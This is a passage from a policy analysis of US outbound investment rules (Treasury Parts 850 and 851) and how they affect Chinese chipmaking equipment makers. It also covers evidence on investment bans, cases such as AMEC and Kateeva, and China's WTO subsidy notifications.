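The most important exception is for publicly traded securities. Americans may buy shares of a listed Chinese equipment maker even if the same investment in a private company would be illegal. They may also buy shares in American mutual funds and similar registered funds that hold such stocks. Neither exception applies if the investor gets a board seat or other rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders.

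A separate exception lets limited partners join a foreign fund if they commit no more than $2 million or if the fund gives them a binding promise not to use their money for covered deals.

The remaining exceptions are narrower. An American may buy out all the Chinese owners of a company. The Treasury can also exempt a deal if that serves the national interest. The proposal would remove the duty to report deals of up to $50,000, but prohibited deals would stay illegal at any size.

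The proposal would also let American banks that underwrite stock-market listings hold shares temporarily while selling them to the public. A private company that makes etching machines could then hire an American bank for its listing, and Americans could buy its shares once they traded. The rules mainly keep American investors out of such a company until it goes public.

### Which machines the rules cover

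Part 850 bans investment in any company that develops or produces front-end equipment designed for the volume fabrication of chips, according to a chart by the law firm Pillsbury. The wording has no limit based on how advanced the chips are, so it covers even a company that makes etching machines for 20-year-old processes. The ban also covers equipment for volume advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together, and anything designed exclusively for use with EUV lithography.

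Other chipmaking equipment is outside Part 850. The rules' notifiable class for semiconductors covers companies that design, make or package chips, not those that build the machines. Mayer Brown's *Treasury Releases Proposed Rule To Implement COINS Act* (2026) therefore describes the duty to report investments in certain equipment makers as new.

| Equipment | Part 850 (in force) | Part 851 (proposed) |
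|---|---|---|
| Front-end machines for advanced chips | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Front-end machines for mature-node chips | Prohibited | Prohibited or notifiable (summaries differ) |
| Items for use with EUV lithography machines | Prohibited if exclusively for EUV | Prohibited |
| Items for use with DUV lithography machines | Not covered | Prohibited |
| Machines for advanced packaging | Prohibited | Prohibited |
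| Other packaging machines | Not covered | Notifiable |
| Test equipment | Not covered | Notifiable |

The DUV change is the most significant for this industry. Part 850 already bans investment in companies that build complete DUV lithography machines, because those machines are front-end equipment. But companies that supply the light source, lenses or other parts can fall outside the current ban, because their products are not exclusively for EUV. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the proposal would cover items "designed or intended for use" with DUV equipment. It would also drop the word "exclusively" from the EUV ban, so a supplier could no longer avoid that ban by making a part that also suits other machines.

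These suppliers matter because China's first home-grown immersion machines still rely on many critical Japanese components. The wider ban would affect start-ups that try to replace those components. How far it would extend beyond parts depends on the meaning of "for use with". The ban could plausibly cover the machines that coat wafers before lithography, and perhaps the quartz used to make masks.

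#### Whether mature-node machines would move to the notifiable class

Nearly all the changes to the equipment rules tighten them. The possible exception is mature-node front-end machines. Part 850 now forbids investors from buying into private makers of these machines, but Rhodium Group places "back-end, test, and mature-node equipment" in the proposed notifiable class. If that reading is right, the proposal would legalise some of these deals.

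Other summaries suggest the opposite. The National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the current semiconductor prohibitions remain and expand. Mayer Brown describes a "continued prohibition" on advanced fabrication and packaging equipment, with a duty to report certain equipment "not otherwise banned". This could mean that the Treasury now intends to ban only advanced machines, but "advanced" may just be the law firm's shorthand, since Part 850 does not limit its ban on front-end machines to advanced ones.

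These accounts are consistent if the ban still covers all front-end machines for volume production and the notifiable class covers the rest, such as machines for laboratories or pilot lines. Some of that equipment would be for mature-node chips. None of the summaries describes the change as a relaxation, and it would be surprising if so many lawyers had missed one. A move to the notifiable class is therefore possible but far from certain.

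Whether the Treasury treats mature-node equipment separately matters because the same company often sells to both mature-node and advanced fabs, and experience with older processes helps it build better machines. If the Treasury does separate the two, it will need a technical test to classify machines that can be used in both kinds of fab.

### How a government list turns a notifiable deal into a prohibited one

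Under Part 850, an investor may not make an otherwise notifiable investment in a company on certain US government lists. One of these is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology.

This rule currently makes almost no difference to equipment makers. Investment in a private maker of front-end machines is illegal whether or not the company is on a list. Investment in a company that makes only test equipment is not notifiable, and the rule prohibits only deals that would otherwise be notifiable.

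Part 851 would change that by creating a notifiable class for equipment. It would also make the list rule stricter by adding the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. According to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), a deal would also become illegal if any affiliate or subsidiary of the target were on one of the lists. Akin says the proposal defines affiliates as companies that control the target, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner.

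This effect could reach many companies in state-owned groups. The Commerce Department added NAURA to the Entity List in December 2024. If NAURA's parent, Beijing Electronics Holding, also controlled a small maker of test equipment, that company would be NAURA's affiliate, and an American could not invest in it while NAURA stayed on the list. Minority stakes held by the Big Fund would probably not make companies affiliates of one another unless the stakes gave the fund control.

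Investors would also have to keep checking the lists. The Pentagon put AMEC on the 1260H list in January 2024 and removed it that December, after AMEC sued. Under the proposed rules, a change like that could turn an illegal investment into a merely notifiable one.

### Four deals under both sets of rules

Suppose an American venture fund wants to buy 10 percent of a private Chinese start-up that is developing an etching machine for commercial fabs. Part 850 forbids the deal because the fund is a US person, it is buying shares, and the start-up is developing front-end equipment for volume fabrication. The ban applies even though the machine is unfinished and the stake is small. Under Part 851, the deal would still be illegal if the machine were for advanced chips. If the machine were only for mature-node chips, the result would depend on the unsettled question above. On Rhodium's reading,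 the fund could invest but would have to tell the Treasury within 30 days of closing, as long as neither the start-up nor any affiliate was on one of the lists.

The same fund could buy into a private maker of test equipment today without reporting the deal, as long as it made sure that the company did no covered work, such as building inspection machines that fabs use before the circuits are complete. Under Part 851, the fund would have to report the deal, and could not make it if the list rule applied.

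The proposed ban on AI investment could also block the test-equipment deal. The draft counts a company as developing AI even if it only builds products that extend the abilities of someone else's model. The National Law Review's *COINS Act Proposal* article concludes that this definition could include most Chinese companies with AI-enabled products. If a test-equipment maker sold software that used AI to sort faulty chips, investment in it could be banned, even though its machines alone would only make the investment notifiable. The AI rule could also cover makers of mature-node machines, so it might undo much of any relaxation for them.

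An American index fund, by contrast, can buy shares in AMEC, which makes etching machines. The shares trade in Shanghai, and both sets of rules make an exception for public securities as long as the fund gets no special rights. A new Pentagon listing of AMEC would not change this under the outbound rules, because the list rule converts notifiable deals into prohibited ones, and this purchase is not notifiable. AMEC would usually receive no money from the purchase.

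In the last deal, an American pension fund wants to commit $50 million to a venture fund run from Singapore by people who are not US persons. The venture fund plans to invest in Chinese etching companies. Because the commitment is above the $2 million limit in Part 850, the pension fund may join only after getting a binding promise that its money will not go into covered deals. The managers can still buy into the etching companies with their other investors' money and use the pension fund's money elsewhere.

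Part 851 would keep this arrangement but make joining late riskier. Dechert reports that the Treasury thinks buying into a fund that already owns covered companies may be an indirect covered deal. If so, the promise would not be enough, because the exception for limited partners applies only to the rule on future investments. A pension fund that joined before the Singaporean fund had bought anything would be safer than one that took over another investor's stake years later.

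### Enforcement

The U.S. Treasury Department has received about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They concerned the semiconductor and AI industries and came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals.

These notifications probably contain very little about equipment makers. Under Part 850, an investment in a company that only makes equipment is either illegal or outside the rules, and investors don't have to report either kind. The count therefore doesn't show how much American money reached equipment makers or how much the ban kept away. Part 851 would produce the first regular reports on American investment in makers of test and ordinary packaging equipment.

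The Treasury imposed its first penalty in July 2026 and announced it in October. It fined Amidi, the parent of the Silicon Valley start-up investor Plug and Play, $200,000. A Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, without reporting it. The Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring, according to the National Law Review's article *Revised Outbound Investment Rule*.

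The fine in the Amidi case was more than twice the investment, although the deal itself was legal. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the deal or $250,000 adjusted for inflation, whichever is greater. For a $10 million investment, it would be $20 million. The Treasury can also force the investor to sell. The Amidi case shows that the Treasury can find small deals and is willing to penalize the investors. It is weaker evidence about enforcement of the ban on equipment investments, because it concerned a missing report in another industry.

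Part 851 would give the Treasury more ways to find violations. The public could confidentially send it information about Chinese companies, and notifications would have to contain more detail. The Treasury does not plan to publish a list of covered companies for now, so investors would still have to work out what each target makes.

### Allied and Chinese counterparts

American rules cannot stop a European or Japanese fund from buying into a Chinese equipment maker unless the fund has an American parent, adviser or decision-maker. The effect of the rules therefore depends largely on whether other governments adopt similar ones.

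In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their investors' deals abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021, and report by the end of June 2026. The recommendation is not binding and does not prohibit any investment. Japan and the Netherlands had no ban comparable to the American one when Part 850 took effect. Taiwan has long required its companies to get government approval before they invest in mainland China.

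Rhodium Group expects Washington to use the economic security provisions of recent trade agreements to press its trading partners to align their investment screening with its own. American investors have a reason to support this, because they lose deals to foreign competitors that face no such limits. The pressure may be strongest in biotechnology, where American drug companies could lose access to Chinese research that European ones could still buy.

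Beijing is also building up its own outbound restrictions, according to Rhodium Group. If China also limits American ownership of its technology companies, some of the deals that Washington forbids could not happen even without the American rules. An American exemption would be of little use to an investor who still needed Beijing's permission.

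## Whether restricting investment slows the equipment makers

A ban on foreign investment can deprive an equipment maker of money and of help, such as advice and contacts. The ban slows the company only if it needed these and cannot get them elsewhere. The money at stake is now small. American investors had almost left Chinese start-ups by the time the US ban took effect in January 2025, and Chinese chip companies kept raising billions without them. Help is harder to replace. AMEC, one of China's leading equipment makers, got a lot of help from American investors, but mostly before it listed its shares in 2019.

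### How much funding a ban can remove

The loss depends on how much of a company's funding came from the restricted investors, and on how much of that others replace:

lost funding = share from restricted investors × (1 − share replaced by others)

Reliable values for Chinese equipment makers do not exist, so the cases below are only illustrations.

| Illustrative case | Share from restricted investors | Share replaced | Funding lost |
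|---|---|---|---|
| American investors at their recent share, mostly replaced | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| American investors at their earlier share, mostly replaced | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| American investors at their earlier share, not replaced | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| All foreign investors, if allies adopt the ban | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The first three cases use the American share of all Chinese start-up funding in early 2025 (under 2 percent) and in 2017–2018 (over 20 percent). The last case uses 40 percent, which is close to a rough upper limit on the foreign share of equity investment in equipment makers, based on Ebrahimi's figures. The true share is probably far lower. The replacement rates are assumptions. All four cases count only money from investors, so a company that also has sales and bank loans would lose a much smaller part of its budget.

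The share replaced can even be negative if the departure of some investors drives others away. Something like this happened in the United States after 2018, when a law widened the screening of foreign investment in American start-ups. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) reviews a study by Paine that compared the industries most affected by the law with other industries. Chinese venture firms funded about 39 percent fewer start-ups in the affected industries, and the total number of venture-funded start-ups there fell by 10 percent.

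Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10 percent of funding rounds, so their retreat alone should have reduced funding by roughly 4 percent. Much of the rest of the decline probably came from American venture firms that used to invest alongside Chinese partners. These firms cut their investment in US start-ups by about 29 percent relative to their investment elsewhere. In the formula, the share replaced was roughly minus 150 percent.

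A ban on American investors could hurt Chinese start-ups in the same way, but China has large state funds ready to invest instead, which the United States did not.

Losing funding slows an equipment maker only if three further conditions hold. The company must have planned to spend the money on developing machines rather than save it or buy a competitor. It must be unable to replace the money from savings, loans or sales. And a lack of money must be what limits its progress. A lithography firm that is waiting for Japanese components, or for time in a fab to test its machine, would wait just as long with more cash. Even if the company does slow down, the industry as a whole may lose very little if another Chinese company is building a nearly identical machine.

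The effect also depends on how much funding a company loses. If a start-up has raised enough money to last two years, losing 5 percent of it would make the money run out about five weeks sooner. Losing 20 percent would make it run out almost five months sooner, which could put the start-up out of business if it needed that time to win its first order.

### The American retreat began years before the ban

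Several organisations have tracked the retreat, but they measure different things. Rhodium Group and the National Committee on US-China Relations estimated only the American venture investment, in a report covered by the South China Morning Post. S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) counts the full value of funding rounds that included an American venture firm, so its totals include other investors' money. The data company Preqin, whose figures appear in Digital Watch's *China's govt push boosts VC investments in AI and semiconductors*, counts venture investment from all foreign countries. Dealroom's *2025年第一季度中国科技投资报告* (2025), a report on Chinese technology investment, gives the American share of the money start-ups raised.

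| What the figures count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| American venture investment (Rhodium Group) | $17.4 billion in 2018 | Under $4 billion in 2019 |
| Foreign venture investment (Preqin) | $67 billion in 2021 | $19 billion in 2023 |
| Rounds with an American venture firm (S&P Global) | $8.26 billion in 2022 | $3.93 billion in 2023 |
| American share of venture funding (Dealroom) | Over 20% in 2017–2018 | Under 2% in early 2025 |

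These series cannot be combined, but they all show that investment fell before the restrictions took effect. By Rhodium's estimate, American venture investment fell by more than three quarters in 2019, four years before President Biden's order. *Contesting coercion* (Pan, Liu and Chen 2024), using S&P data that include private equity as well as venture capital, puts the fall from 2018 to 2022 at 72 percent. In the first quarter of 2024, while the Treasury was still writing its rules, rounds with American venture firms totaled only $280 million. That is an annual rate of about $1.1 billion, 86 percent less than in 2022.

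The order may still have caused some of the decline after August 2023, because investors react to rules they expect. In CNN's *US investment curbs deal 'major blow' to Chinese startups* (2023), published the day after the order was announced, the Silicon Valley firm DCM said it was already consulting its lawyers. DCM did not invest in chips and was concerned about AI. Pan and colleagues also report, partly from interviews, that the order frightened investors away from Chinese industries it did not cover.

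S&P Global's figures by industry allow a rough test of whether the order drove investors away from the sectors it named, in which case technology should have lost more than other industries. The value of rounds in technology, media and telecommunications fell by about 80 percent from 2022 to 2023, compared with about a third in all other industries. Most of this gap comes from a single $2 billion round for an apparel company in 2023. Without that round, the other industries fell by about 74 percent, only slightly less than technology. This figure exaggerates their fall, because it leaves out the largest deal of 2023 but not of 2022. The comparison is also weak evidence because the order existed for less than five months of 2023 and the technology category is much broader than chips.

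Investors also had many other reasons to leave China. Rhodium attributed the 2019 decline in investment to the trade war, political uncertainty and a cooling Chinese technology sector. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, adds that Beijing has insisted since about 2020 on Chinese ownership of strategic technology companies.

Chinese investors also pulled back. According to Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024), Chinese start-ups had raised $26 billion by September 2024, more than 82 percent below the 2021 peak, and the decline extended to funds that invest in yuan. Preqin found that domestic investment was stable up to 2023, so either Chinese investors pulled back later or the two datasets count investment differently. A ban on American investors does not directly explain why Chinese investors invested less.

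### Chip companies kept raising money

Chip companies did much better than start-ups in general. Venture investment in Chinese chip companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $22.2 billion in 2023, when foreign money was disappearing, according to Preqin. Half of the 2023 total came from three deals, mostly involving city authorities and the company that manages the Big Fund. The other deals still totaled about $11 billion, more than all investment in 2022.

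Investment in Chinese chip companies also did not collapse in the first year of the ban. S&P Global (2026) counted $7.71 billion of private equity and venture investment in these companies in 2025, only 6 percent less than in 2024. There were 286 funding rounds, more than three times as many as in the United States and Europe combined. By comparison, Chinese start-ups as a whole raised $12.2 billion in the first half of 2025, about 38 percent below the average pace of 2024 (S&P Global, 2025).

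These totals cover the whole chip industry, and much of the money goes to fabs. The two largest deals of 2025, for the chipmakers Hefei Wanxin and YMTC, made up a third of the total, and all the investors S&P Global names in them are Chinese. Equipment makers benefit indirectly, because fabs with new funding can buy more machines. But the figures do not show how much a young company that builds etching or lithography machines could raise, and the ban on equipment investment mainly affects such companies.

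Young companies may also have been the ones most short of money before the retreat. Cong, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China*, found that most funding for Chinese start-ups was already domestic and that growing companies had no great trouble raising it. Earliest-stage funding seemed harder to get than in the United States. The worst obstacle was the strict rules on stock-market listings, which made many technology companies wait or list abroad.

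#### HongShan's unspent money

Americans had also committed money to Chinese funds before the ban, and some of it was still waiting to be spent. In July 2022 the venture firm Sequoia China raised about $9 billion for technology and health care (Chen, 2022, *Sequoia China has raised $9 billion to invest in tech*). The money came from pension funds, endowments and family offices in the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. AVCJ (2022), an Asian private equity trade publication, put the total at $8.8 billion and reported that some investors were already holding back from China.

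Sequoia China separated from its American parent in 2023 and renamed itself HongShan. The Information found that three years after raising the money, HongShan had invested only a quarter of it because it could not find enough good deals. That left about $6.6 billion uninvested, more than the $4.8 billion of private and foreign share investment that Ebrahimi counted in equipment makers from 2021 to 2023.

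HongShan invests across technology, consumer companies and health care, so equipment makers would probably have received little of its money anyway. Its experience is still evidence against the idea that Chinese start-ups generally lack investors. Caproasia reports that HongShan has since also raised a new fund in China of 18 billion yuan, or about $2.4 billion.

### The help that American investors gave

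Money from a Chinese state fund may be a poor substitute for an investor who knows the industry. The most detailed account of the help such investors give is *The CCP's Investors*, a 2024 report on five American venture firms by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The committee found that the five had put more than $1 billion into over 150 Chinese semiconductor companies. Walden International, a Californian firm that specialises in chips, made about 140 of these investments. Walden reported most of them only as ranges, which add up to between $0.8 billion and $2.2 billion.

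These figures don't reliably measure American money in equipment makers. Most of the companies the committee describes design, make or package chips. The committee also counted investments from the firms' yuan funds, some of which had no American investors.

The committee says venture firms introduced Chinese companies to foreign markets, taught their founders to run a business, found staff for them and made them more credible to other investors. A first-time founder might benefit from all four kinds of help. Walden told the committee that young companies often expect advice from their investors because they have no revenue and have not yet grown. A partner at GGV, another of the five firms, compared the job to being a part-time therapist for founders who face decisions such as layoffs.

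Much of this evidence comes from venture firms' descriptions of their own services, which they have reason to make sound valuable. The committee was also building a case for restrictions. It cites research that companies with foreign venture investors are more likely to list abroad and to work with prestigious law firms, bankers and accountants. The investors may have picked companies already headed for foreign markets, so this does not prove that they made the companies better. An equipment maker that sells to Chinese fabs and lists in Shanghai has less use for these contacts.

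There is better evidence that venture investors in general are useful. Cong and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that these investors monitor start-ups, make them more professional and may increase innovation. Those studies are not specifically about foreign investors in China, so they do not show whether an American investor helps a Chinese company more than a Chinese investor would.

#### Whether Chinese state funds can give the same help

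Pan and colleagues studied this using the idea of the "middle technology trap", Chinese scholars' term for when a country masters existing technologies but fails to create new ones. They interviewed 14 company managers, engineers, investors, university researchers and officials, mostly in southern China, and attended a closed seminar on state venture capital. They conclude that government guidance funds have partly replaced the lost American money, but have not taken over the Americans' role in connecting Chinese start-ups with foreign engineers, customers and investors.

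The interviews suggest that impatience and local politics weaken the state funds. Dollar funds may wait ten years or more for a return, while yuan funds usually aim to sell within five, and state funds may seek to recover their money even sooner. Many local funds also require the companies they back to invest in the area, even if local industries have little to do with the company's technology.

Impatient investors could be a serious problem for equipment makers, whose machines take years to develop and test. But the Big Fund has been more patient than the interviews suggest, since its first phase still held shares in Piotech after eleven years.

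The companies interviewed worked in biotechnology, electric vehicles, renewable energy, electronics and household appliances, and none was an equipment maker. Pan and colleagues found that companies run by experienced entrepreneurs or by people who had returned from abroad had kept innovating because they already had foreign contacts. They expect the damage to fall on newer companies without such contacts. If they are right, an investment ban would do little to NAURA or AMEC today but could matter more for a start-up.

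### AMEC's American backers

AMEC is the clearest case of American investors helping a Chinese equipment maker. Its founder, Gerald Yin, had spent much of his career at Applied Materials and Lam Research, AMEC's American rivals in etching. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Walden invested about $38 million in AMEC between 2005 and 2019, in dollars and yuan. The American chip designer Qualcomm invested $7.1 million through Qualcomm Ventures, starting in 2006.

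| Year | What happened at AMEC | Would the present US ban have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Walden's first investment | Yes |
| 2006 | Qualcomm Ventures' first investment | Yes |
| 2014 or later | The Big Fund buys a stake | No, because the buyer is Chinese |
| 2019 | AMEC lists in Shanghai | Not to ordinary purchases of listed shares |

AMEC's chief executive had never run a company before, so Walden's help may have mattered as much as the $45 million. Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, and another Walden executive served on AMEC's board. Tan has said he advised AMEC on strategy and building its team, found it new shareholders and partners, and helped it develop customers.

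Tan was also on the board of SMIC, which buys machines from AMEC, from 2001 to 2018. With seats on both boards, he was in a good position to get AMEC's machines into a fab for trials. The committee does not show that he arranged any trials or sales. If he did, this probably helped AMEC more than his firm's money did.

AMEC's technical knowledge is more likely to have come from Yin than from its investors. He had worked on etching during his career, and an investment ban would not have stopped him from moving to China. American companies have sued AMEC over trade secrets and patents, but these disputes concern how it got its technology, not who paid for it.

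A ban would have hurt AMEC most in its first decade, when it was a private, unlisted company and alternative Chinese funding was scarce. By Pan and colleagues' account, the first government guidance fund dates from 2002, and ministries did not issue the rules that let such funds spread until 2005, the year of Walden's first investment. The Big Fund dates from 2014. AMEC could perhaps have found the money anyway, since Walden's 2004 investment memo listed Chinese government support as an advantage of the deal. But Chinese money would surely have replaced a smaller share of the lost investment than it would today. By 2022 China had 2,107 state funds, with 6.5 trillion yuan in confirmed contributions.

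The US ban took effect twenty years after Walden's first investment. It cannot undo what AMEC learned, and AMEC is now rich enough to invest in other companies itself. The ban could still affect a new company in the position AMEC was in around 2005, such as a start-up working on EUV light sources. But that company could turn to thousands of state funds and hire engineers and managers who had already built equipment businesses in China.

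### When China buys the foreign company

Inward screening applies to Chinese investment abroad, which can give China a finished product and its engineers and customers.

In 2016, Beijing E-Town completed its purchase of Mattson, an American maker of dry stripping machines. Later that year, another Chinese investor tried to buy Aixtron, a German maker of deposition machines for LEDs and power electronics. Germany withdrew its approval in October, and the bid collapsed after President Obama prohibited the sale of Aixtron's American business in December.

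The decision kept Aixtron's patents and staff out of Chinese ownership, but it did not stop Chinese engineers from building a competing product. AMEC developed its own machines for making LEDs and became a leading supplier of them. This took AMEC years, while Beijing E-Town got Mattson's machines as soon as the sale closed.

A Chinese investor may not need to buy a whole company to get its technology. Paine and colleagues describe Kateeva, an American start-up that built inkjet printers for making OLED displays. Its American investors lost interest because the business needed so much capital, and in 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including the display makers BOE and TCL. In 2019 it borrowed from a Chinese finance group, and its founders and senior engineers then began to leave. Its manufacturing and intellectual property appear to have moved to China.

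The US government could not have blocked the 2016 investment in Kateeva, because CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, could then review only deals that gave a foreign buyer control. The 2018 law extended its powers to some non-controlling stakes. Even with those powers, blocking the investment might only have made Kateeva fail sooner, since nobody else was offering enough money.

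#### Evidence that investors learn from the companies they fund

Statistical studies support the fear that such investments transfer knowledge. Akcigit and colleagues, whose work Paine and colleagues review, studied foreign corporations' investments in American start-ups from 1976 to 2015. After an investment, companies in the investor's home country filed more patents in the start-up's field, and the investor became more likely to cite the start-up's patents. The effect was largest where the investor's country lagged behind, and for Chinese investors it was two to three times the average.

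Paine's study of biotechnology comes closer to testing investment screening itself. Before the 2018 law, American and Chinese start-ups working on similar treatments tended to advance together if they shared a Chinese investor. After the law, this link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind. Screening may therefore slow the spread of knowledge. However, drug development is very different from making chip equipment, and the study cannot prove that the law protected national security.

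The harm to American companies is easier to see than any effect on China's equipment makers. S&P Global (2026) reports that private equity and venture investment from mainland China and Hong Kong in the United States fell from $26.1 billion in 2021 to $6.0 billion in 2025. Paine showed that American start-ups in the affected industries raised less money overall. Those that did get a first round were less innovative on average than before. Biotechnology companies with Chinese investors became more likely to suspend drug projects or license them to others.

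Whether screening is worth this cost depends on how harmful the loss of knowledge is. In Akcigit and colleagues' economic model, tighter barriers make sense if the security cost equals about 2.3 percent of GDP, a figure they based on US spending on nuclear deterrence. If the cost is lower, letting in more foreign investment is the better policy in the model.

These studies are weaker evidence for outbound controls, because they mostly measure what the investor learns from the company. When an American fund buys into a Chinese etching start-up, that kind of learning is unlikely to bring valuable technology to China. The knowledge would have to pass from the investor to the start-up. Paine and colleagues think this can also happen, especially when the investor is a corporation from a more advanced country. Among AMEC's investors, Qualcomm Ventures fits that description better than Walden, but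 Qualcomm designs chips and does not build chipmaking machines.

### The case for controls

Supporters of investment controls value the signal they send as well as the money they stop. In Business Standard's *US proposes rule to crack down on high-tech investments in China, others*, Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research organisation, argues that the proposed rules signal to markets that the US government is watching where American capital goes. The reaction to the 2023 order suggests that such a signal can discourage investors well before a rule takes effect. But it can deter only those who would otherwise invest, and by early 2025 few Americans were still investing. The signal may be more useful for preventing their return if relations improve or Chinese technology shares boom.

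Another argument for the ban is consistency. The United States forbids its companies to sell some parts and machines to Chinese equipment makers, so it seems odd to let American investors fund Chinese replacements. Something similar happened in October 2021, when Walden invested $35 million in SJSemi, a Chinese chip-packaging company that the Commerce Department had added to the Entity List about a year earlier. The ban closes this gap for private makers of front-end machines, but not for listed ones. Consistency is a reason to have the ban even if it hardly slows China, but it isn't evidence that the ban does slow China.

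The loss of expert help is the best reason to expect investment restrictions to slow progress. A state fund can replace an American investor's money more easily than it can replace Tan's knowledge of the industry. But the outbound rules generally let a Chinese company hire American advisers without selling them shares, and China also has many more experienced people of its own than it did in 2005. The ban probably makes good advice somewhat harder to find for founders without foreign contacts, but there is no good estimate of how much this slows them down.

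### The case against controls

The most obvious objection is that other investors can replace American money. Chinese chip companies raised almost as much in the first year of the ban as in the year before, and HongShan had more money than it could place. Supporters can reply that state funds cannot spend the money they use to replace American investment on something else. They can also cite Paine's finding that the loss of one group of investors can drive others away. But American investors were no longer important when the ban began. With their share at 2 percent, total investment would fall by only 5 percent even if other investors withdrew 1.5 yuan for every yuan the Americans withdrew.

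A ban also deprives the United States of information. Investors with board seats see a company's plans and problems, and American authorities can question American investors. The House Select Committee on the CCP could describe AMEC's early funding in such detail partly because it could question Walden and Qualcomm Ventures. But this source of information was already shrinking. GSR Ventures, another of the five firms, refused to disclose exact amounts for several investments, citing Chinese data rules, and another firm said that Beijing was pressing venture firms not to cooperate. A duty to report investments, like the one the Treasury proposes for test equipment, preserves more information than a ban, but it will help little if Americans no longer invest in the companies it covers.

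The last cost falls on American investors, who give up possible profits and pay for legal checks. A partner at the venture firm Race Capital told CNN in 2023 that the order had gone too far and that Washington should not limit investors' freedom. The National Law Review expects the new proposal to add compliance work for investors who put money into other people's funds. Little of this has to do with chipmaking equipment, however. The proposal's broad bans on investment in AI and biotechnology would affect many more deals, and a ban limited to private equipment makers would cost most American investors almost nothing, for the same reason it would take so little money from China.

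## What governments and companies must already disclose about subsidies

Listed Chinese equipment makers publish their state grants and tax breaks every year, as Chinese accounting and stock-market rules require. China's government also reports its subsidies to the WTO, but those reports describe programmes instead of companies, and they leave out the Big Fund. Unlisted firms such as SMEE and SiCarrier publish almost nothing. European and American disclosure rules add little public information, because they rarely apply to Chinese equipment makers and most filings under them stay confidential.

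| Duty | Who reports | Is the report public? | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO notification | The Chinese government | Yes | None |
| Annual accounts in China | Listed companies | Yes, except for secrets | Fines of up to 10 million yuan for the company |
| EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation | Companies that make large acquisitions or bid for large public contracts in the EU | Mostly not | Up to 10% of worldwide annual sales |
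| US merger filings | Companies that make large acquisitions in the United States | No | Daily fines |
| US securities filings | Companies listed in the United States | Yes | Fines and investor lawsuits |

### China's reports to the WTO

Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, a subsidy is a financial contribution from a government or public body, such as a grant, loan, tax break or share purchase, that gives the recipient better terms than the market would offer. Article 25 requires members to report every two years on all subsidies that are also "specific", meaning limited to certain companies or industries. The standard form covers each programme's purpose, legal basis, type of recipient, budget and duration, but not the names of the companies that received the money. Reporting a programme is not an admission that it breaks the rules.

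China has reported its subsidies late and, in the U.S. government's view, very incompletely. The table is based on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *2025 Annual Subsidy Enforcement Report to Congress*.

| Submitted | Years covered | What the notification contained |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2001–2004 | Central government programmes only |
| 2011 | 2005–2008 | Central government programmes only |
| 2015 | 2009–2014 | Central government programmes only |
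| 2016 | 2001–2014 | First local programmes, many of which had already ended |
| 2018 | 2015–2016 | Central and local programmes, with semiconductors "drastically under-reported" |
| 2019 | 2017–2018 | About 500 programmes, with at least two from every province |
| 2023 | 2021–2022 | Over 150 programmes, mostly social welfare or others that China did not need to report |

China also reported on 2019 and 2020, which the American account skips.

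These notifications would reveal little about an equipment maker even if they were complete. *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2025) compiles all of them up to 2022 into a database and finds that each entry usually bundles many separate policies. The average central programme has an annual budget of 12.6 billion yuan, about ten times the grants that NAURA recognised in 2025. About 60 percent of the central entries are tax breaks, and the notifications don't show what these cost or who benefits.

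#### How complete the notifications are

Xiang and her co-authors defend China's record. They checked China's notifications against Chinese legal documents and news reports and confirmed at least 70 percent of the programmes, which account for 99 percent of the reported money. They also identified 12 new tax breaks from 2021 that China clearly had to report, and it had reported all of them.

For their most ambitious test, Xiang and colleagues collected 3,559 mentions of subsidies from American tariff cases. In these cases, US officials investigate whether to impose countervailing duties on Chinese goods and list the subsidies they think the producers received. After dropping the vague mentions, the researchers found about 80 percent of the rest in China's notifications. The missing subsidies were not concentrated in any particular kind of industry. The researchers concluded that China probably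 does not deliberately hide subsidies to strategic industries.

This is weak evidence about chipmaking equipment. The test counts mentions of subsidies, not money, so one missing loan programme could be worth more than dozens of small grants. It also covers only goods targeted in American tariff cases, such as steel, aluminium and solar panels. The data describing each industry end in 2013, the year before the Big Fund began. Above all, the database contains only the four forms of support that China reports: budget appropriations, grants, interest discounts and tax breaks. It excludes state share purchases and cheap loans from state banks.

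That omission matters especially for chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents American chip companies, cites an OECD finding that China is almost alone among the major chip-producing economies in giving much of its support through share purchases. The American complaint and the defence by Xiang and colleagues can therefore both be true, because China may report most of its ordinary programmes and still leave out the form of support that has mattered most to its chip industry.

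#### Why the Big Fund is missing

China has never notified the WTO of the Big Fund or the local chip funds, which were still missing from its notifications in September 2025 (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). According to the association, China argues that the funds are private equity and so fall outside the agreement. When WTO staff raised the issue in their 2024 review of Chinese trade policy, Chinese officials replied that government investment funds operate on market principles, but did not give the funds' total size. XM's *China's industrial support programmes lack transparency, WTO says* reports that the review named semiconductors among the industries affected by an "overall lack of transparency".

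China's answer has some legal logic. If a fund buys shares on the same terms as a private investor, the company gets no special benefit and there is no subsidy to report. The chip association replies that the agreement also covers private bodies that carry out a government's instructions and payments into a "funding mechanism". The Chinese government called for the fund in its 2014 plan for the chip industry, and the finance ministry is the largest shareholder of the third phase.

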